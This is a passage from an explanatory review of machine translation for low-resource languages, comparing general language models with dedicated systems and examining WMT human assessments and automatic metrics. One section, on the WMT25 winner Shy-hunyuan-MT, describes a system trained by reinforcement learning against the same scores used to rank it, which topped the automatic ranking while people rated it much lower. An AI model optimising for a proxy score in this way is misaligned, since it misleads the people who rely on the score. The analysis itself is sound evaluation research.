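In the competition, a correct answer without an explanation earns few marks. This distinction is useful because a model could often get a translation right without being able to state the rule, or the other way round (the correlation between answer and explanation scores was only about 0.5). A model might also have seen an answer in training, since some problems and solutions are online. Letting a model revise its solution over several rounds improved its score. Giving it a reference grammar of the language made no significant difference, as in the translation experiments, although grammars that use a different spelling from the puzzle may have added to the difficulty.

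A good score shows that a model can find a pattern in a small amount of data and apply it to a new case. This is part of translating an unfamiliar language, and it's the part that went wrong with the Xibe bell. But a puzzle is designed so that the examples contain everything a contestant needs. Contestants can work out all the words in the new sentences, the rules have no unexplained exceptions, and there is usually one right answer. To translate a nurse's leaflet into Kanuri, a model may need a word, such as the one for "dehydration", that it can't deduce from the material it has. It also has to know which of several grammatical sentences a Kanuri speaker would actually say.

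In another test by Lian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated to and from 204 languages without supporting material. It often produced no translation for the languages with the fewest resources. Quality again depended strongly on how much text a language had, but not on its script.

Models generally translate Japanese well, yet on the deliberately difficult grammar test by Burkert and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.04 in Japanese and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.09, both close to chance. Models can rely on familiar Japanese phrases without having to work out the rules because they were trained on an enormous amount of the language, but they can't do this with Kalamang or Xibe.

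## Comparisons of general models with dedicated translation systems

Researchers compare general models, such as those behind chatbots, with dedicated translation systems, such as Google Translate, by running both on the same texts. The best results have usually come from a system trained to translate the language in question, but that system often started as a general model.

### Fifteen systems on 22 language pairs

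*Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) tested 15 systems on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 sentences per pair. The general models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Aya and DeepSeek families. The dedicated systems were Google Translate, two sizes of NLLB, and Tower-Plus-72B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fine-tuned for translation.

Tower-Plus and Google Translate had the highest COMET scores for most pairs. Large general models with broad multilingual training, such as Gemma 3 27B, Aya Expanse 32B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, had comparable scores. Tower-Plus is bigger than any of the general models except DeepSeek, so specialising in translation may not explain all of its lead.

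Most of the general models did noticeably worse on Arabic to Hebrew, English to Tamil and Khmer to English. NLLB's scores varied less between language pairs, as one would expect, since its developers set out to cover 200 languages, while most general models learn mainly from English or Chinese.

The 10 language pairs that didn't include English scored lower on average than the 12 that did. Qian and Scherrer attribute this to the dominance of English in the available data, but the texts also differed. Those for the English pairs came from the 2020 WMT competition, and the others came from TED talks, Swiss government documents and a Chinese–Korean collection. TED talks, for example, may be harder to translate than news stories.

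Extra text in the answers may also have lowered the automatic scores of the general models, but not those of Google Translate and NLLB, which return only the translation. With the first prompt, several general models surrounded their translations with explanations. The researchers tried three prompts and kept the one that gave the cleanest output, but they couldn't guarantee that they had removed all the extra text.

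### How much of a model's vocabulary a language uses

Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and it must build all its text from them. Qian and Scherrer suspected that models translate badly when a language uses only a small part of this vocabulary. They measured that part with the token activation rate:

token activation rate = number of different tokens in a sample of the language ÷ number of tokens in the model's vocabulary

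For example, they split 3,000 Arabic sentences into tokens with the vocabulary of Qwen3-4B, which has 151,669 tokens. The sentences used 2,469 different tokens, so the rate for Arabic is 2,469 ÷ 151,669, or 1.63%. Despite its name, the rate depends only on the sample and on how the model divides text, and doesn't measure anything inside the network.

Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had low rates in nearly all the models and were also the languages in the three weakest pairs. A low rate may be another sign that the model has to break words in these languages into small pieces.

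To compare the rate with translation quality, the researchers added the rates of the source and target languages for each pair. The correlation with COMET scores was between 0.47 and 0.72 for every model they could measure except DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without reasoning, where it was 0.32. Even the highest correlation, 0.72, accounts for only about half of the variation in COMET scores.

The rate is probably a rough guide to how much text in a language a model was trained on. Qian and Scherrer checked this with BLOOMZ and EuroLLM, whose developers published each language's share of the training data. Across ten languages per model, the rank correlation between share and rate was 0.77 for BLOOMZ and 0.67 for EuroLLM.

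The guide can be wrong about a particular language. Tamil made up 0.50% of BLOOMZ's training data and Gujarati only 0.07%, but Gujarati had the higher rate (2.30% against 1.73%). The shares listed for EuroLLM also add up to 113.5%, so they can't all be parts of the same total. And the rate can't explain differences in translation quality between models with the same vocabulary, such as the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B.

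### Distance between languages

Chinese, French and Italian all have high rates, but Chinese to French scored well below French to Italian. Qian and Scherrer therefore compared the scores with six measures of the distance between two languages from the URIEL database. The measures cover family relationship, geography, grammar, two aspects of sound, and all recorded features together.

Translation quality correlated most consistently with grammatical distance between the languages (−0.18 to −0.59) and with distance across all features (−0.35 to −0.57), so more distant pairs tended to score lower. With only 22 pairs, a correlation weaker than about 0.42 could easily be due to chance, and many of these correlations were weaker than that. For the two NLLB models, geographical distance had the strongest correlation with quality, at about −0.5.

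How closely the source and target languages were related had little effect in any model. Languages with very little text still seem to benefit from a well-documented relative elsewhere in the training data, but this test did not measure that effect.

The effects of distance and vocabulary are also hard to separate. Khmer and Tamil have low rates and are very different from English, while French and Italian have high rates and are closely related to it. Correlating the scores with one factor at a time can't show which matters more.

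### Longer reasoning for less familiar languages

Reasoning models wrote somewhat longer traces when the target language had a low token activation rate. The correlation was −0.26 across the four reasoning models in the main test and −0.30 in a repeat with two others, Olmo 3 and K2-Think-V2. This is a weak link, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in trace length. Qian and Scherrer suggest that the models are compensating for lower proficiency in the language.

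To see whether the extra reasoning helped, the study compared each reasoning model with the same model or a similar one without reasoning. It then correlated the change in COMET score for each language pair with the average length of the reasoning traces.

| Reasoning model | Correlation between trace length and change in COMET |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.57 |
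| K2-Think-V2 | 0.07 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | −0.98 |

For Qwen3-4B, gains from reasoning were larger on language pairs with longer reasoning traces. English to Tamil, for example, had long traces and a large gain. But the difficulty of the pair could explain both, because a small model that is weak in Tamil has more room to improve there than in German.

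DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp showed the reverse, with an almost perfect negative correlation. A correlation that close to −1 is unusual in translation data, and one or two pairs with very long traces and failed translations could produce it. Reasoning had helped the same model in the low-resource round-trip chains.

These results are all correlations, and Qian and Scherrer don't claim causation. Their test texts have also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of the translations. Most of the 13 languages have plenty of text, so the study is better evidence about French and Korean than about languages like Quechua.

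### Small models in 200 languages

Song, Li and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence on languages with less text in *Are Small Language Models the Silver Bullet to Low-Resource Languages Machine Translation?* They tested general models from 2024 on FLORES-200, a set of sentences that people translated into about 200 languages. Most of the models had between 1.5 billion and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on an organisation's own computers, which matters to a bank or government office that can't send documents to an outside company.

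The models translated into English, and Gemma 3 27B scored the translations from 0 to 1. Smaller models tended to have larger drops in score between a well-documented language and a related language with less text, such as from German to Luxembourgish or from Polish to Silesian. Many African, Austronesian and Indigenous American languages had the lowest scores.

The researchers then tried to improve two small models in Luxembourgish by distillation, which means training them on the output of a stronger model. They collected about 621,000 pieces of Luxembourgish text, mostly from news articles and dictionary examples, and had the stronger model translate them into English. They trained the small models on the resulting pairs in both directions.

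Models read a low-resource language better than they write it, and this arrangement takes advantage of that. The stronger model only had to write English, while the small model learned to write Luxembourgish from text written by people. Human checkers marked 92% of a sample of the English translations as fully correct.

The table gives chrF++ scores on 300 recent news items and on FLORES-200. The stronger model for the last row was GPT-4o-mini.

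| System | Into Luxembourgish, news | Into Luxembourgish, FLORES | Into English, news | Into English, FLORES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLLB 3.3B | 37.0 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.6 | 43.1 | 74.2 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, before | 22.7 | 20.8 | 47.4 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, after | 59.7 | 42.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 |

On news, the distilled Gemma beat NLLB by more than 20 points both into Luxembourgish and into English. On FLORES, NLLB scored higher, by 6.9 points into Luxembourgish and 3.7 into English. Gemma also matched or beat a general model 35 times its size, except on FLORES into Luxembourgish, where it trailed by less than half a point.

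The news test gave Gemma an advantage. Gemma had been trained on earlier news articles, and a language model had produced the English side of the test, which the researchers then checked by hand. A model trained on GPT-4o-mini's English is likely to score well against similar English. NLLB also tended to stop partway through a text, which lowered its scores. An organisation translating Luxembourgish news could reasonably choose the small Gemma model, but the FLORES results favour NLLB for more varied texts.

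When NLLB replaced GPT-4o-mini as the teacher supplying the English translations, Gemma's score on news into English fell from 77.0 to 57.6, and the small models began ending translations early, as NLLB does. BLEU-type scores into Luxembourgish nearly doubled when the models were trained on all of the data rather than a quarter of it. Training only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, produced less than a fifth of the full gain on news into Luxembourgish.

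### From Luxembourgish to Khasi

Luxembourgish is an easy case in some ways, because it is close to German and the researchers had a lot of text. They repeated the method with only 10,000 sentences each in Assamese, Khasi and Ukrainian, using Llama 3.2 3B as the small model. These are the judge's scores with GPT-4o-mini as the teacher.

| Direction | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Assamese | 0.37 | 0.65 |
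| Assamese to English | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| English to Khasi | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Khasi to English | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| English to Ukrainian | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Ukrainian to English | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Song and colleagues treat 0.8 as the threshold for a good translation, and none of these scores reaches it. The gains were largest where the model initially scored lowest. The model couldn't be compared with NLLB on Khasi, a language of northeast India, because NLLB doesn't support it.

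The model unexpectedly scored higher translating into Khasi than from it, probably because the judge isn't good enough at Khasi to spot bad translations. The score of 0.30 for translating into English is more reliable, since the judge only had to assess the English.

### Sorbian with further training

Upper and Lower Sorbian are Slavic languages of eastern Germany with about 30,000 and 7,000 native speakers. For a competition at WMT 2025, the Sorbian language centre WITAJ supplied roughly 187,000 sentence pairs with German for Upper Sorbian and 172,000 for Lower Sorbian, which is more translated text than most languages of their size have.

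*Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task LLMs with Limited Resources* (Okabe, Dementieva and colleagues, 2025) compares the teams' results with those of sotra, the centre's own translation system, on 4,000 sentences per language. Teams had to start from a Qwen2.5 model with no more than 3 billion parameters. The scores are chrF++ for translation from German.

| System | Upper Sorbian | Lower Sorbian |
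| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B, no further training | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| sotra, compressed version used online | 79.1 | 75.9 |
| sotra, full version | 81.5 | 77.4 |
| TartuNLP, from Qwen2.5 3B | 86.3 | 78.2 |
| National Research Council Canada, from Qwen2.5 1.5B | 87.2 | 78.2 |

After further training, the Canadian model beat the full version of sotra by 5.7 points in Upper Sorbian and by 0.9 in Lower Sorbian. Without that training, the general model was about 65 points behind sotra in both languages.

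The comparison is a little unfair to sotra, which is older and was trained on less data. It has about 56 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the Canadian model, and it is faster. When the organisers heavily compressed TartuNLP's model to speed it up, the compressed model fell slightly behind sotra's online version in Lower Sorbian.

All these scores are also unusually high for a low-resource language, partly because the test sentences came from the same kinds of text as the training data. The native speaker who ranked the Lower Sorbian output found even the best translations unsatisfactory overall.

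The Canadian team trained its model only to translate, and the model lost some of its other abilities. It answered 29% of questions from Upper Sorbian language exams correctly, compared with 43% for the 3B model without this training. TartuNLP trained its model on a mix of translations, general instructions and other Sorbian text. That model answered 58% correctly and translated almost as well as the Canadian team's. A general model can therefore become a good Sorbian translator and remain useful for other tasks.

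### Sorbian without further training

*PluraMath*, a 2026 benchmark of mathematics problems, tested newer reasoning models, without further training, on 300 sentences from each of the same two Sorbian tests. The best chrF++ score was 17.6 in Upper Sorbian, from Ministral 3B, and 18.1 in Lower Sorbian, from Qwen3.5-35B. Taken at face value, these scores were 60 to 70 points below those of the competition's winners.

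These scores are probably wrong, because the same models scored just as badly in languages they handle well. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.4 from Dutch into English and 9.4 from Ukrainian into English. Yet its one published translation from Ukrainian, about a printed medical chip, is almost identical to the reference. It even has "inkjet printers", although the Ukrainian literally refers to ray printers and several other models wrote "laser".

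Unrelated sentences score about 10. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) shuffled the references so that each translation was compared with the wrong sentence, and the scores were still 10 to 13. Something similar may have happened in the PluraMath test. Missing translations make the results harder to interpret, since Qwen3.5-122B returned nothing for 99% of the Lower Sorbian sentences but scored 13.3.

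The test also ran three models with and without reasoning, and the results conflicted. In Upper Sorbian, reasoning raised Ministral 3B's score from 5.7 to 17.6 but lowered Qwen3.5-0.8B's from 15.7 to 1.2. Given the doubts about the scoring, neither change is strong evidence of how reasoning affects translation.

To build its benchmark, the team had native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science recommend a translation system for each of 18 languages after a small trial. They chose DeepL for ten languages and a model adapted to the language for five, including TartuNLP's for both kinds of Sorbian. They chose Gemini, a general model, only for Turkish, Amharic and Chuvash.

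Speakers then corrected the translations of 500 mathematics problems in each language. They changed 379 of TartuNLP's translations into Upper Sorbian and 440 into Lower Sorbian, despite its high scores in the competition. They changed 496 of Gemini's translations into Chuvash and 126 into Amharic. For Hindi and Odia, where the speakers had chosen a model tuned for Indian languages, they changed fewer than ten.

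The correction counts can't be used to rank the systems, because only one system translated each language and some speakers may have been stricter than others. Some corrections also fixed damaged formulas rather than language errors. But the Sorbian figures suggest that when a model trained on one kind of text translates another kind, its output can need a lot of correction.

### A constitution in Nheengatu

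Some languages have no dedicated translation system to compare general models with. Meta's Omnilingual MT supports more than 1,600 languages, which is under a quarter of the world's total. Omnilingual MT, Google Translate and NLLB all lack support for Nheengatu, a language spoken by 6,000 to 10,000 people, mostly in the Brazilian Amazon.

In 2023, Brazil's Supreme Court and National Council of Justice published a Nheengatu version of the country's constitution, translated by 15 Indigenous translators. Carraro and colleagues combined this translation with dictionary examples, school books and transcribed conversations to make about 14,500 Nheengatu-Portuguese sentence pairs. They then added a Nheengatu language tag to NLLB and fine-tuned the model on these pairs.

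NLLB is a good starting point for systems that translate into Indigenous languages of the Americas. AmericasNLP runs a regular competition for this task, and its organisers enter a fine-tuned NLLB model as a baseline. In 2025, only one team beat it, in one language, by 0.82 chrF++ points.

The Nheengatu system's chrF++ scores depend heavily on the kind of text.

| Text | Into Nheengatu | Into Portuguese |
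| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles of the constitution not used in training | 32.8 | 38.1 |
| Short sentences, mainly from dictionaries | 64.5 | 58.8 |
| Transcribed conversation | 47.5 | 49.4 |

Overlap with the training data partly inflates the dictionary scores. An earlier IBM system scored 69.1 when translating into Nheengatu, but it was tested on short sentences drawn at random from the same collection it had trained on. The team's model scores 64.5 when tested the same way, but that score does little to predict how either system would translate a law.

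Competing spellings lower the scores, as they did for Romansh. Nheengatu has at least four written traditions, and even the constitution spells the plural of "state" as *istadu-ita* 63 times and *istadu-itá* 23 times.

### NLLB and Qwen trained on the same sentences

The Nheengatu study compares the two kinds of model more directly than most studies do. Carraro and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter NLLB translation model and Qwen3.5-2B, a general model, on the same sentences. They trained each model three times and compared the two in both translation directions on the three kinds of text.

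NLLB appeared to win all six comparisons. But the team had saved several versions of each model during training and had chosen between them differently. For NLLB they kept the version with the best chrF++ score, and for Qwen the one that best predicted the text of the development set, which was an early version. When they scored later versions of Qwen, most of NLLB's lead disappeared:

- NLLB won by 1.9 points on the constitution into Nheengatu.
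- Qwen won on the dictionary sentences in both directions, by 1.5 and 3.2 points.
- The other three comparisons were too close to call.

The dictionary sentences overlap most with the training data, so Qwen may have scored higher on them because it memorized more of that data. The constitution better tests translation of new text, and there the dedicated system still scored slightly higher in the harder direction. The comparison doesn't cover the largest general models, which might do better or might have learned very little of the language.

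The choice of training text mattered much more than the choice of model. Adding conversations and some other material to the training text raised the system's conversation scores from about 23 in both directions to 46.8 into Nheengatu and 49.8 into Portuguese, while its scores on written text hardly changed. Doubling the size of NLLB improved every kind of translation into Portuguese, but into Nheengatu it helped only with the dictionary sentences.

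Large general models did little to improve the translation system. When one revised the system's Portuguese translations, the score fell by 0.2 points. The team also used Claude Fable 5 to translate a French version of *The Little Prince* into Portuguese, then paired the result with an existing Nheengatu translation. Training on these extra pairs lowered the score on the constitution.

### Supplying the right legal terms

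Legal terms caused many of the remaining errors in the translated constitution. The system usually got the grammar and article numbers right but missed terms such as "civil registry" and "death certificate", which the written sources translate inconsistently or not at all.

A user can give a general model a glossary in the prompt. Carraro and colleagues trained NLLB to accept similar hints by inserting the Nheengatu equivalent after a term in the Portuguese sentence. On the final test, the hints raised the share of glossary terms that appeared in the output from 47.8% to 57.3%, while chrF++ fell by 0.6 points. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for a legal text, but the hints made translations of conversation worse.

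In development tests, a stricter method that forced the system to include the terms raised the share of terms included from 62.6% with hints alone to 83.3%, but the system got stuck repeating itself in 8.2% of sentences, up from 1.3%. Some of these outputs were many times longer than the reference and contained lists that were not in the source. The chrF++ score fell by less than a point because it favours recall over precision, so that even a correct translation repeated three times would still score 71.

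## Human assessment and the reliability of automatic scores

Few of the scores in these comparisons came from people who read the low-resource language. The largest regular test that uses such readers is the general translation task at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. In 2025, its assessors gave the best system 94.9 out of 100 for translations into Bhojpuri and 9.8 for translations into Maasai.

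### How WMT tests systems

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Competing teams entered 36, and the organisers ran the other 24, which were mostly general models. People assessed the output in 16 language pairs.

The organisers looked for recent texts that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. For English, they used newspaper opinion pieces from February 2025, conversations on the social network Mastodon from March and April, an amateur story published in April, and automatic transcripts of short YouTube clips. Each source had about 9,000 words. Translation agencies produced the references. Systems received whole documents, divided into passages of roughly 100 words or more, so they could use the context when translating a pronoun or a repeated name.

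Strong systems get similar scores on easy texts, so the WMT organisers looked for hard ones. They used a program that reads only the source text and predicts how well systems will translate it. They kept the news articles, conversations and clips with the lowest predicted scores, then removed garbled ones by hand. They had too few stories to select them this way. After collecting the translations, they had people assess the half of the material on which the translations differed most. A system's WMT score is therefore probably lower than its score on everyday text would be, and the gaps between systems are probably wider.

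For 14 of the 16 pairs, assessors used ESA, with two ratings for each passage. Professional translators used MQM for the other two pairs.

The budget for human assessment covered only about 18 systems per language pair, so the organisers chose them using an automatic ranking. They took the eight highest-ranked open systems with no more than 20 billion parameters, then filled the remaining places with the next highest-ranked systems of any kind. Any good system that the automatic scores ranked too low for selection therefore received no human assessment.

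### Bhojpuri and Maasai

The table compares human scores for translation from English into Bhojpuri and Maasai with those for Ukrainian, which has plenty of digital text. Bhojpuri is related to Hindi and has tens of millions of speakers in India and Nepal. Maasai is a much smaller language spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. A company called Toloka recruited the assessors for all three languages.

| Translator | Ukrainian | Bhojpuri | Maasai |
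| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 94.9 | 9.8 |
| Human reference | 87.3 | 92.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude 4 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8 | 77.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 76.4 | 5.2 |
| Command A | 84.0 | 72.6 | 1.3 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 88.4 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Lowest score of any system assessed | 79.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Different people assessed each language, and some are stricter than others, so Gemini's higher score in Bhojpuri than in Ukrainian doesn't show that it translates better into Bhojpuri. The spread of scores within a language is more informative. The best and worst systems are 10.5 points apart in Ukrainian and 93 points apart in Bhojpuri, or 59 without the lowest scorer, Shy-hunyuan-MT. A user's choice of system could therefore matter much more in Bhojpuri than in Ukrainian, where it makes little difference.

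Two other systems, Algharb and Wenyiil, scored about 91 in Bhojpuri, close to the human reference. Both teams started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it further for translation. NLLB, the dedicated translation system, scored 75.6, slightly below DeepSeek-V3. Gemma 3 27B, a general model about eight times the size of NLLB, scored 56.0.

The Maasai scores are harder to interpret. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that the systems' translations are largely unusable, and they found that systems often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. But the assessors gave the professional human translation only 9.6. Either that translation was very bad, or the assessors applied a standard that almost no translation could meet. They might, for example, have spoken a different variety of Maasai from the translator.

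Assessors marked an average of 1.4 errors per passage in Maasai and 3.7 in Bhojpuri, yet scored the Maasai far lower. The Maasai assessors may have marked whole passages as a single major error, which would make sense if the text was in Swahili, but that doesn't explain the score for the human translation. The safest conclusion is that they rejected everything they saw, so their scores can't show whether Gemini's Maasai is slightly useful or not useful at all.

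### Gemini and the human translators

Among the machine systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs. The exceptions were Egyptian Arabic, where GPT-4.1 won, and Chinese, where Algharb did. Gemini also matched or beat the human reference in 10 of the 15 pairs that had one.

Human translators still did better in several languages. In Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini's 77.6; in Estonian, the scores were 83.1 and 78.8. These languages have less text than Ukrainian but far more than Maasai, so scarcity of text alone doesn't determine where human translators do better. The comparison also depends on the quality of the human reference translations. WMT's translators are professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues note that their work doesn't get the editing a published book or sworn translation would.

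Gemini ran with reasoning switched on, while the organisers switched it off for Qwen3-235B. Gemini generated 16.4 million tokens for the main test, compared with 3.5 million each for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. It cost about $251, compared with $32 for GPT-4.1 and $60 for Claude 4. Gemini was not also run with less reasoning, so its lead doesn't show whether reasoning traces help.

### The winner of the automatic ranking

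Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, but it did worse in the human evaluation.

| English into | Human score | Best machine score | Place among machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2nd |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2nd |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 4th |
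| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5th |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 7th |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | joint 12th |

The size of the drop varies a lot by language. Human evaluators ranked the system second in Czech and Russian, which is impressive for such a small system, and among the best in Italian and Korean. In Icelandic it was 14 points behind Gemini, and in Egyptian Arabic it failed almost completely.

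For most pairs, the automatic ranking combined five scores. Two came from model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The others came from XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference. To put the five on a common scale, the organisers calculated

scaled score = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th-percentile score)

and averaged the results. They left the weakest quarter of systems out of the denominator so that one terrible system couldn't squeeze all the good ones together.

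Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it with reinforcement learning, using a larger version of XCOMET and a model judge as the reward, so the training rewarded much the same things as the ranking. Other teams used automatic scores at the last step, when their systems chose from many candidate translations either the one with the highest quality score or the one most similar to the other candidates. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic results might favour systems that select their output this way.

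### How optimising for a score goes wrong

Every automatic score underrates some good translations and overrates some bad ones. A program that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates therefore tends to choose overrated translations as well as good ones.

In a simple model, the score equals the true quality plus an unrelated random error, and both follow a normal distribution. Then

share of the apparent gain that is real = *r*²

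where *r* is the correlation between the score and the true quality. With a correlation of 0.9, about 81% of the improvement is real. With a correlation of 0.4, only 16% is real, and the other 84% comes from choosing translations that the score overrates. A team that looks only at the score can't tell these cases apart, because in both of them the number goes up.

Unreliable automatic scores are a particular danger in low-resource languages, where they often correlate more weakly with human assessments. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. As training changes the model's output, its translations may become unlike any in the scoring model's training data, and the correlation may weaken further.

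Cohere entered CommandA-WMT, a version of Command A with further training that also chose among candidate translations, and the organisers ran the original model. In the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, where 1 is best, CommandA-WMT scored 4.1 and the original 8.6, but its human score was only 34.6, compared with 74.0 for the original. Its human scores were between two and six points higher than the original's when translating from English into Czech, Italian and Ukrainian, so its training did improve some translations, but the automatic ranking did not show that Arabic was different.

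### When the output is in the wrong language

When asked for Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in books and news. The assessors gave most of those systems less than 5 points. Many Egyptians could understand such a translation, so a score of 3 reflects the use of the wrong variety, as happened with Romansh, rather than a loss of meaning.

Scores that don't take the requested language into account can't properly penalise output in the wrong language. CometKiwi, for example, takes only the source and the translation as input. Kocmi and colleagues found that it didn't reward systems for copying the English text. Human references averaged 0.55, texts with the first quarter left in English averaged 0.46, and fully untranslated texts averaged 0.23. But English is easy to recognise. It is much harder to tell Egyptian Arabic from Modern Standard Arabic,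 or Marathi from the Hindi that some systems produced instead.

The instructions for the two model judges did specify the target language, but their scores were only part of the combined ranking and evidently weren't enough to correct it.

The rank correlations below compare the automatic and human rankings of the 18 machine systems assessed in each language. For the automatic ranking, the organisers used chrF++ alone for Bhojpuri and Maasai and the combination of five scores for the other languages.

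| English into | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Icelandic | 0.95 |
| Bhojpuri | 0.83 |
| Chinese | 0.68 |
| Maasai | 0.27 |
| Egyptian Arabic | −0.27 |

In Egyptian Arabic, systems with higher automatic scores tended to get lower ratings from people. Chinese has far more text than Icelandic, but its automatic scores correlate less with human ratings, partly because the Chinese systems were so close in quality that small errors could change their order. The Icelandic systems ranged from 10.5 to 77.6, so almost any sensible score would get most of their order right. A high correlation across a wide range of systems is therefore weak evidence that a score can be used to choose between the best two.

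### Trained scores in languages they never saw

Kocmi and colleagues used chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had established that the trained scores work in those languages. They had also found that different scores agreed least in Bhojpuri, Maasai and Marathi.

COMET is usually built on XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on about 100 languages. Maasai and Northern Sámi are not among them. COMET still produces a score for a Maasai sentence, but the score may reflect features that have little to do with meaning, such as length, names and borrowed words. Some scripts also cause problems when the text is split into tokens. If two different letters become the same "unknown" token, COMET can't distinguish them. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a guide to the 2026 conference, lists two papers on problems of this kind.

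Even in better-documented languages, different scores often rank the same translation differently. The organisers ranked all the systems' versions of each passage by each score and divided each ranking into ten equal groups. For 24% of the translations, the highest and lowest placings were at least six groups apart. For 6%, they were at least eight groups apart, which means the translation ranked near the top on one score and near the bottom on another.

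chrF++ avoids the problem of unknown languages because it only compares strings of characters. But it depends entirely on the reference. In Bhojpuri, assessors gave the reference 92.6, and chrF++ put the same three systems on top as people did. In Maasai, they gave the reference 9.6. Ranking systems by their resemblance to a translation that the assessors rejected is unlikely to reveal which system is best. chrF++ ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in Maasai and Gemini eighth, while people put Gemini first.

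### What changed in 2026

The organisers' plan for the next competition addressed several of these problems. WMT (2026) added Northern Sámi, Ladin, Ligurian, Kazakh, Eastern Armenian and Belarusian, all translated from English. The partners included language institutes for Ladin and Ligurian, two small languages of northern Italy, which should make it easier to find competent translators and assessors.

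People were to assess every system except obviously broken ones, so the organisers would no longer use automatic scores to choose which translations people saw. The organisers also dropped the preliminary automatic ranking. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes the new procedure, in which an assessor scores several translations of the same text at once. This should reduce the effect of strict and lenient assessors, because someone who takes 20 points too many off every translation still gets the differences between them right.

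The plan was less suited to scores that need references. It encouraged human translators to correct machine output rather than translate from scratch, and many language pairs would have no human reference. A corrected machine translation usually keeps much of the original wording, so string-based scores may favour the system that produced it, or similar systems.

Finding assessors was difficult even for widely spoken languages. In July 2026, WMT removed English-to-Korean translation from its separate test of automatic scores because it couldn't get human assessments.

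Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), a November report on a new family of translation models, gives scores for recent systems on the competition's texts. Two models graded the translations from 0 to 100. Averaged over 20 language pairs, including Kazakh, Armenian and Belarusian, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5, Claude Opus 5.5 89.2, Gemini 4 Argon 87.1 and Tencent's largest new model 85.6. Tencent left out Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian, the three languages with the least text.

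### Model judges overtake trained scores

The 2026 conference also tested how well automatic scores predict human ones. Of the eight language directions WMT prioritized, seven were into fairly well-documented languages such as German, Indonesian and Icelandic, and the eighth was English to Northern Sámi.

*Hy-MT3* reprints the main results for these eight directions. The first column below measures agreement on individual passages by comparing the difference in automatic scores between two translations of the same passage with the difference in their human scores. The second column measures how well each method ranks whole systems. A score of 1 is perfect in both columns.

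| Method | Passages | Systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The two strong judges used no reference translation, yet they agreed with people much better than XCOMET did. This is a good reason to distrust earlier findings based on small differences in XCOMET scores, such as the half-point gain from drafting and revising in the Cohere study.

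XCOMET also did worse than the much simpler chrF. Possible reasons include the mix of languages and the use of references made by correcting machine output. Tencent's own grading method, TransRubric, also used Gemini 3.6 Flash and scored 0.744 on passages and 0.920 on systems, so its more detailed instructions made little difference.

In the report's own table, the judge based on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, did worse on passages than chrF, COMET and XCOMET. This contradicts the report's statement that all the judges based on language models clearly beat the conventional scores. A judge's reliability depends on the model behind it, so a result for one judge can't be applied to another.

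The averages are also weak evidence about Northern Sámi. A judge that scored 0.78 on passages in the seven other directions and only 0.43 in Northern Sámi would still average about 0.736.

### Judges that know the language poorly

The 2025 competition provides a more direct test of a judge in languages it handles less well. Kocmi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Command A grade the human references. Command A, which Cohere had not optimised for Icelandic, Estonian or Serbian, scored the Icelandic reference 15.0 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, the Estonian one 12.4 lower and the Serbian one 7.8 lower. In the other languages, the average difference was about 5 points.

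Human assessors, however, rated the Icelandic reference higher than every machine translation. Command A's low score therefore seems to come from its weak Icelandic rather than a bad translation. Japanese is an exception, because Command A supports the language but still scored the Japanese reference 8.9 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, even though human assessors rated that reference best too.

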